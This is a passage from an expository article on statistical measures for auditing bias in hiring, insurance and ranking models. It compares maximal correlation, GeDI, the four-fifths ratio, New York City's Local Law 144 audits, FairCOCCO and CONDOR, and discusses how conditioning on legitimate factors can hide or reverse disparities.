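With two equal age groups and 10% of people selected, the bound then allows a gap of 60 points. This rules nothing out, because the gap would be only 20 points even if every selected person came from one group. The actual gap between the older and younger halves is below 0.02 points at every cutoff.

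This case also shows why Witsenhausen's theorem needs batches. For a single applicant, if a function of age and a function of score each have mean 0 and values between −1 and 1, their average product can't exceed about 0.0001. But in a batch of 6,931 applicants, there is a 50% chance that at least one is over 100. Someone who sees only the ages and someone who sees only the scores can both tell whether the batch includes such a person, and they will always agree. So ρ* is 1, although hardly any individual decision depends on age.

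The value of 1 is correct for the people over 100. Among ten million applicants, 1,000 would be over 100, and an employer who hires by highest score would reject them all. A measure that averaged over the whole population would barely reflect this. The value is misleading only if a reader takes it to describe how strongly age affects applicants in general.

An auditor can tell the two situations apart by plotting the optimal transformation of age, which here is about 100 for people over 100 and −0.01 for everyone else. Without those people, ρ drops to 0. The third singular value of the full table is also 0, so there is no other dependence. A group this small produces a high ρ only if almost no one else scores 0. If 1% of all applicants scored 0, including everyone over 100, the correlation between being over 100 and scoring 0 would be only about 0.10.

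The coefficient computed from a sample depends on which applicants happen to be drawn. A random sample of 1,000 applicants has about a 10% chance of including anyone over age 100, so two honest auditors who use exact ages and scores could publish very different coefficients for the same model. Setting a minimum group size in advance avoids this, but the auditor should then check the smaller groups separately.

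Holzmann and Klar mention a long-standing complaint that maximal correlation is close to 1 for too many distributions. One of their simulations suggests that this can happen even without an exact coincidence. They drew 10,000 points from a bivariate Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that Pearson correlation doesn't exist. The ACE estimate of maximal correlation was 0.992, but the rank version of the Lancaster correlation, which limits the influence of extreme values, was 0.718.

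Selection rates for this distribution can be calculated exactly. People whose attribute lies outside the middle half of its range have a 67% chance of a score outside the middle half of the score range, compared with 33% for everyone else. This 33-point gap is far smaller than the 99 points that a ρ of 0.992 would allow. A cutoff at the median score produces no gap between the upper and lower halves of the attribute.

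### Who is worse off

Maximal correlation has no direction, and plotting the optimal transformations only partly shows which group is disadvantaged. For the earlier table with three age bands and three score levels, the plots would show correctly that middle-aged people tend to get middling scores. Whether that is bad for them depends on the cutoff:

| Rule | Youngest | Middle | Oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
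| Select high scores only | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Select middle and high scores | 50% | 80% | 70% |

The middle band has the lowest selection rate under the strict rule and the highest under the lenient one, so no single direction attached to the coefficient could describe both. An auditor who knows which cutoffs the employer uses should publish each group's selection rate at those cutoffs next to the plots.

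### Generalized Disparate Impact

*Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* (Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi, 2023) makes three criticisms of maximal correlation. One is that sample estimates overfit, which makes them depend on technical choices and hard to interpret. Another is that maximal correlation picks up differences in spread even where an auditor objects only to differences in the average score. In the paper's example, scores vary more as the attribute increases, and a third variable might explain this in a way that raises no ethical concern.

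The remaining criticism is that maximal correlation ignores scale. Insurer A charges from $600 to $1,200 depending on age. If it cut every price's difference from the $900 average by 90%, its prices would run from $870 to $930. Customers would surely consider that fairer, but ρ would still be 1 and r would still be −0.99.

Their alternative, Generalized Disparate Impact (GeDI), works as follows:

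1. Choose some functions of the attribute, such as age and age squared. This choice is called the kernel.
2. Fit the score to these functions by ordinary linear regression.
3. Add up the absolute values of the coefficients, leaving out the intercept.

If the kernel contains only the attribute itself, the result is the absolute slope of the regression line,

GeDI = |Cov(S, T) / Var(S)|.

For Insurer A this is 21,000/2,250, or $9.33 per year of age, and it falls to $0.93 with the shrunken prices. With two groups coded 0 and 1, it equals the absolute difference between the group averages. Giuliani and colleagues prove that it then matches an older fairness index, the Disparate Impact Discrimination Index. So the simplest version of GeDI is a linear audit in the score's own units.

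Larger kernels can detect curves. Insurer B's U-shaped prices have a GeDI of 0 when the kernel is age alone, and 70.5 when it also includes age squared. However, the 70.5 depends on the zero point chosen for age. If age is measured from 50 instead of from birth, the fitted curve is the same but GeDI drops to 0.70, because most of the 70.5 came from the coefficient on age. Giuliani and colleagues report their experimental results relative to the original data's value, which helps with comparisons but doesn't fully remove this problem.

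GeDI is transparent to calculate but lacks several properties of maximal correlation. It has no fixed maximum, and its value depends on which variable comes first. A value of zero also doesn't establish independence, because the score itself is never transformed. For example, if two equally large groups have normally distributed scores with the same average but standard deviations of 1 and 2, GeDI is 0. Yet a cutoff two units above the average selects 2.3% of the first group and 15.9% of the second. An auditor might want to ignore this difference in spread when the scores are prices, but in hiring it can affect who gets a job.

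Scale also matters less when scores are used for hiring than when they are used to set prices. Shrinking all the scores towards their average by the same factor leaves everyone's rank unchanged, so an employer who hires the top tenth would hire the same people. Maximal correlation ignores scale, which is an advantage when the scores are used to rank people.

GeDI is easier to put into training, and a developer can use it to allow a straight-line relationship while forbidding curves. But it does not guarantee fair results on new data. Giuliani and colleagues limited GeDI in models that predict violent crime in US communities. When race was a binary attribute, predictions from gradient boosting (which combines many small decision trees) had 21% of the original data's GeDI in training and 27% on held-out communities. When the attribute was the share of Black residents and the kernel included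 powers up to 5, the figures were 22% and 92%.

### The four-fifths ratio

US employers have long used a simpler test, in which they divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Under the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, agencies generally regard a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact. According to a summary on Mondaq, an employer whose ratio is below four fifths must conduct a formal study to show that the procedure is related to the job.

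In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. OPM, the federal personnel office, then removed references to them from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, plans to rescind them. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027 and would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The rescission still appears to be pending.

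Whatever its legal future, the ratio of selection rates measures dependence, because for two groups and one yes/no decision it equals 1 only when the decision is independent of the group. Its size is harder to interpret because it depends on the share of people the employer selects. With two groups of equal size, selection rates of 44.4% and 55.6% give a ratio of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.11. Rates of 95% and 99% give a ratio of 0.96, but the correlation is slightly higher, at 0.12, and one group's rejection rate is five times the other's.

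### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted the detailed rules in April 2023 in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*. Under these rules, the audit of a tool that selects people must calculate the selection rate of each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, and the ratio of each rate to the highest.

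For tools that produce scores, auditors use the "scoring rate", the share of a category's members who score above the median of the whole sample. The rule gives the example of a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". In that example, 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. The lowest ratio by race and ethnicity is 0.58. The employer must publish these figures, but the rule doesn't set a minimum ratio for passing.

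In September the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) described the law as the first of its kind in the nation. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale writes that it expects DCWP to enforce the city's rules more aggressively in general. The city takes its audit categories from the EEO-1, a workforce report that employers file with the federal government. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed abolishing the filing requirement. If the requirement is abolished, the city might have to define the categories itself.

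Looking at a single point in the distribution has odd results. The test catches the earlier example in which one group pays $1,500 and the other $1,000 or $2,000, which a difference in means misses. Nobody in the first group is above the median, but half of the second group is. It can also miss large gaps at the cutoffs that employers actually use. The table gives the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher one for two equally large groups with normally distributed scores:

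| Difference between the groups | Above the median | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages differ by 0.2 standard deviations | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Same average, but one group's standard deviation is twice the other's | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.001 |

In the first row, the scores would pass a four-fifths test with a cutoff at the median but fail it for an employer who interviews only the top tenth. A linear audit would detect the difference, with r = 0.10. In the second row, neither a linear audit nor the city's test detects anything, although ρ is about 0.40.

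The ratios can miss dependence on attributes outside the required categories, such as age. A tool could give its lowest scores to everyone over 50 and still have ratios near 1 if the sexes and racial groups have similar age profiles. Auditors may also leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must explain why and publish its size and its scoring or selection rate.

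A low enough maximal correlation would guarantee a four-fifths ratio at any cutoff that selects a given share of people. For two equal groups, the selection-rate bound gives the condition

ρ ≤ (1/9) √(b / (1 − b)).

This is 0.111 if the employer selects half the applicants, 0.037 if it selects the top tenth, and 0.011 if it selects the top 1%. An audit of 1,000 people is too noisy to establish values as low as the last two. If the auditor knows the cutoff and the groups, calculating the selection rates directly is better. Maximal correlation is more useful when the vendor sells a score to many employers and doesn't know where each will set the cutoff.

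## Auditing several attributes at once and allowing for legitimate factors

Combinations of attributes, which New York City's bias audits must cover for sex and race, matter because a tool can select women as often as men, and older applicants as often as younger ones, and still treat some combinations of sex and age differently. Suppose a hiring tool has these selection rates, and each of the four groups makes up a quarter of the applicants:

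| | Under 40 | 40 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Men | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Selection is independent of sex and independent of age, so each attribute has a Pearson correlation and a maximal correlation of 0 with the decision, and transforming either attribute alone wouldn't change that. A linear regression on both attributes would also detect no dependence unless it included their product.

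Now treat the pair as one attribute with four values. Each group's selection rate lies 0.1 from the overall 0.5, so the variance of the rates is 0.01. The variance of the decision is 0.25, and

ρ = √(0.01/0.25) = 0.2.

If the rates were 100% and 0% instead of 60% and 40%, the pair would have ρ = 1, while each attribute alone would still have ρ = 0. Single-attribute coefficients therefore don't limit how large the joint coefficient can be. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) makes the same point about true-positive rates and acknowledges that its experiment with several attributes checks them only one at a time.

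Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, call this problem fairness gerrymandering, a term from Kearns and colleagues. They also show a related problem with coarse groups on COMPAS, where a penalty that compared only white defendants with everyone else narrowed the gap between those two groups but left differences between the sexes and among the other ethnic groups.

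### Joint maximal correlation

The definition extends to several attributes by letting f depend on all of them:

ρ(S₁, …, S_m; T) = sup E[f(S₁, …, S_m) g(T)],

with means of 0 and variances of 1 as before. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) confirms that this version still lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 only when the score is independent of all the attributes jointly. Any function of age alone is also a function of age and sex, so the joint coefficient is never below a single-attribute one. A joint value of 0 clears every attribute and every combination.

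The same calculation works for several attributes when they are categorical. The auditor gives each combination of values its own row and takes the second singular value of Q. *MIFair* (2026) also defines demographic groups by such combinations.

Auditing several attributes together requires a larger sample. For a yes/no decision that is independent of the attributes, the estimate of ρ² from n people in K groups averages (K − 1)/(n − 1). With 1,000 people, the square root of this average is 0.05 for the four groups above. Two sexes, five racial groups and ten age bands make 100 groups, which raises the figure to 0.31, more than the true value of 0.2 in the example. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 40,000 people.

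US federal law protects nine classes, according to *Practical Approaches for Fair Learning with Multitype and Multivariate Sensitive Attributes* (Liu, van Breugel et al., 2022). Even if each had only two values, they would make 512 groups. An auditor could need much less data by looking only at single attributes and pairs, which leaves 45 terms to estimate instead of 511, but would miss any pattern that appears only when three or more attributes combine.

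### FairCOCCO

A joint audit has to handle both numeric attributes, such as age, and categorical ones, such as race. FairCOCCO, a kernel measure from Liu, van Breugel and colleagues, does this by comparing people by how similar they are on all the protected attributes together. It is closely related to maximal correlation, but maximal correlation uses only the largest singular value after the trivial one, whereas FairCOCCO sums the squares of all of them and rescales the sum to lie between 0 and 1.

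The two scales are very different. In the hiring example, the sum of squares is 0.04, and the rescaling divides it by √3 because there are four groups. A large sample would therefore give a score of about 0.023. An auditor who read that score as a correlation would think the dependence was negligible.

Liu, van Breugel and colleagues trained neural networks with their measure as a penalty on all the attributes jointly. For comparison, they trained others with Mary and colleagues' maximal-correlation penalty, applied to each attribute separately. The table gives the joint FairCOCCO score among people with the same true outcome:

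| Data and attributes | No penalty | Separate maximal-correlation penalties | Joint FairCOCCO penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities: racial shares | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| KDD-Census: age, sex, race | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Credit Card: sex, education, marital status | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Accuracy was about the same under the two penalties, but the comparison favours FairCOCCO because the table reports fairness using the same score that FairCOCCO's penalty reduces. The comparison is also weak evidence for fairness gerrymandering. On KDD-Census, the networks with separate penalties had a score of 0.10 for age alone, the same as for all three attributes together. Much of the remaining dependence may therefore be dependence on age alone, which a single-attribute audit would catch.

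### Dependence given the true outcome

Many audits test whether the score depends on the attribute among people who are alike in some relevant way. For separation, this means people with the same true outcome. If the outcome is yes/no, the auditor can calculate ρ within each outcome group.

With a continuous outcome such as claim costs, hardly any two people have the same value, so there are no natural groups. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *A Maximal Correlation Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, avoid grouping altogether. When they train a model on continuous data, they penalise, in essence,

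ρ²(T; S and Y) − ρ²(T; Y),

which is how much the attribute adds to the dependence that the outcome already accounts for. (They apply the penalty to the features from which the model computes its score.)

For a yes/no decision, this difference is zero exactly when separation holds. It equals the variance in selection rates across groups among people with the same outcome, averaged over outcomes and divided by the variance of the decision. With a many-valued score, the difference can be zero even when separation fails. If the score is positive for everyone who repays and negative for everyone who defaults, both terms are 1, even if the attribute determines how far from zero each score lies. Summing the squares of all the singular values, instead of using only the largest, would fix this.

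### Equalised residuals

A price should reflect the expected cost, so Grari and colleagues also consider a criterion called equalised residuals, which requires the model's error, Y − T, to be independent of the attribute. In their example, young drivers make more claims. Demographic parity would require the same average price at every age, so older drivers would pay more than they cost. Equalised residuals lets prices rise with risk, as long as the errors don't vary with age.

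Independence of errors from age and separation are different criteria, and neither implies the other. An insurer that charges everyone the same price satisfies separation because a constant is independent of everything, but its errors vary with age whenever claims do. An insurer that charges each age its average cost can have errors that are independent of age, but it fails separation because drivers of different ages with identical claims pay different prices.

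A perfect prediction satisfies equalised residuals, so the criterion need not conflict with accuracy, but enforcing it reduced accuracy in these experiments. On the crime data, Grari and colleagues' equalised-residuals penalty cut the estimated maximal correlation between errors and attribute from 0.47 to 0.38 and raised the squared error by 51%. Their demographic-parity penalty roughly doubled the squared error.

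Maximal correlation may be too strict for this criterion. Suppose 10% of one group and 20% of another default, and a model gives everyone their group's exact rate. The errors are 0.9 or −0.1 in the first group and 0.8 or −0.2 in the second. They average zero in both groups, so r = 0, but a person's group can be identified from their error, so ρ = 1. Insurance prices have a milder form of this problem because the claims of riskier drivers usually vary more. For prices, checking that the average error is the same at every age is probably closer to what an auditor wants.

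### Traces that a linear adjustment leaves

Auditors often have to allow for factors other than the outcome, such as experience in hiring or driving record in insurance. The usual method is to regress the score on the factor and audit the residuals. If the regression is linear and the later test is not, auditors can mistake a nonlinear effect of the factor for an effect of the attribute.

Suppose a score depends only on experience and is highest for people with an average amount, so T = −X², where X is experience measured from its average. Age and experience are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.7. Among people with equal experience, age has no bearing on the score, so an audit that allows for experience should find a dependence of 0. But a linear regression of the score on experience gives a flat line, so it removes none of experience's effect. The Pearson correlation between age and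 the residual is still 0, but the maximal correlation is 0.7², or 0.49, because the squares of age and experience, each measured from its average, are correlated.

Adding squared experience to the regression solves the problem here, but subtracting the average at each experience level is not always enough, however flexible the fitted curve. Suppose juniors and seniors have the same average age and the same average score. Each junior's age and score both lie exactly 1 unit above or below those averages, and each senior's lie exactly 3 units above or below, with independent coin tosses deciding the directions. Age and score are then independent within each level, but subtracting the averages does not remove the dependence in the pooled data. There, the size of a person's age deviation determines the size of their score deviation, so the maximal correlation ρ is 1.

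### An audit of rankings

Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, deal with this problem by removing the factor's effect from many functions of the variables at once. Their auditor has a table of people with their task-relevant features, their protected attributes and their positions in a ranking. The auditor sees no scores and can't query the model. The method, CONDOR, works as follows:

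1. Calculate how similar each pair of people is in features, in attributes and in rank. This gives three matrices, K_X, K_Z and K_R.
2. Form the matrix M = I − K_X(K_X + nεI)⁻¹, where n is the number of people and ε is a small constant, 0.001 by default. Replace K_R with M K_R M and K_Z with M K_Z M, which removes what the features predict.
3. Turn the remaining similarities into distances and calculate their distance correlation. The result lies between 0 and 1.
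4. Fit a model that predicts the attributes from the features, and use it to draw 1,000 artificial sets of attributes. The p-value is the share of sets that score at least as high as the real one.

An older method, partial distance correlation, skips the kernel adjustment. It takes the ordinary formula for a partial correlation and puts distance correlations into it:

(d_RZ − d_RX d_ZX) / √((1 − d_RX²)(1 − d_ZX²)).

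This can differ from zero even when rank and attribute are independent given the features. In simulations with 1,000 people, it reported an effect of the attribute in every setting but one, including settings where the attribute had no direct effect. CONDOR reported an effect only where Ferrara and colleagues had built one in. (They describe one end of their simulation scale inconsistently, first as features unrelated to the attributes and later as features that contain all the information in them. CONDOR's results there are right only under the first description.)

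They then built rankings from real features in COMPAS and Adult, mixing a merit score with a controlled amount of influence from the attributes. As a check, they also replaced the attribute with random noise. CONDOR correctly detected no effect, whereas partial distance correlation and an established kernel test both indicated one.

In a final experiment on five data sets, most attributes showed no influence, but race in the Adult data set showed a direct influence. People in Adult were ranked by income, the data set's own target, so the finding concerns who earns more, not how an algorithm ranks people. Ferrara and colleagues report p-values, mostly as coloured grids, but no CONDOR scores, so the experiments show whether the method detects an effect but not how large it is.

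To interpret a result, they pair CONDOR with a second test that ignores the features. If both tests find dependence, they conclude that the attribute affects the ranking directly, and if only the second test does, that the effect runs through the features. They call it causally impossible for dependence to appear only after allowing for the features.

The hiring example shows that this is possible if age is replaced with a job-relevant feature, such as whether the applicant has a degree, and the rates stay the same. Selection is then independent of sex overall but depends on sex among graduates and among non-graduates, because the two patterns cancel. The proof does not account for such cancellation. CONDOR would probably miss this case too, because it averages the remaining association over the features, and the patterns cancel in that average. FairCOCCO's conditional version avoids the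 problem by attaching the conditioning variable to the attribute before comparing the pair with the score.

A finding of direct influence is also valid only if the auditor recorded every legitimate feature the ranker used. If the ranker used a relevant test result that is missing from the table, and the groups differ on it, CONDOR can attribute the test result's effect to the attribute being audited.

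### When the factor may reflect discrimination

Suppose a company has two equally large groups of staff. Past managers promoted 60% of group A to a senior grade but only 20% of group B. A model now chooses people for a leadership course:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Seniors selected | 50% | 50% |
| Juniors selected | 10% | 10% |
| All selected | 34% | 18% |

Given grade, the maximal correlation is 0. Without grade, it is 0.18, and group A's selection rate is almost twice group B's.

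The reason to condition on grade is that the course may be meant for people with senior experience. An audit that ignored grade would then attribute to the model a difference it didn't create. Lee, Bu and colleagues similarly describe separation as allowing disparities that the true outcome justifies. Liu, van Breugel and colleagues add that demographic parity loses predictive accuracy because it ignores every link between attribute and outcome.

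However, if the promotions were discriminatory, conditioning on grade hides the discrimination that the model passes on. Lee, Antonio and colleagues give the example of redlining, where location stands in for ethnicity. An audit that treated location as a legitimate factor could remove the disparity it was meant to detect. The outcomes an audit treats as true can also be biased. If the outcome is a performance rating from a biased manager, a model that reproduces the bias can satisfy separation perfectly.

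Conditioning can reverse the finding. If members of group B had to perform better to win promotion, seniors in group B will perform better on average than other seniors, and a model that measures performance accurately will give them higher scores. An audit within the senior grade would then show a bias towards group B, even though its members faced a higher bar for promotion.

An auditor can't tell from a dependence measure whether grade is a legitimate factor, because fair and unfair promotions can produce the same table. In the Washington, DC, audit, controls such as driving record accounted for $55 of the racial premium gap, and whether that part is excusable depends on whether those factors are legitimate. An auditor can at least publish the coefficient with and without each disputed factor. If the company kept records of its promotion decisions, the auditor can also check them by comparing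 promotion rates among people who performed equally well on a measure that the managers who decided promotions didn't control.
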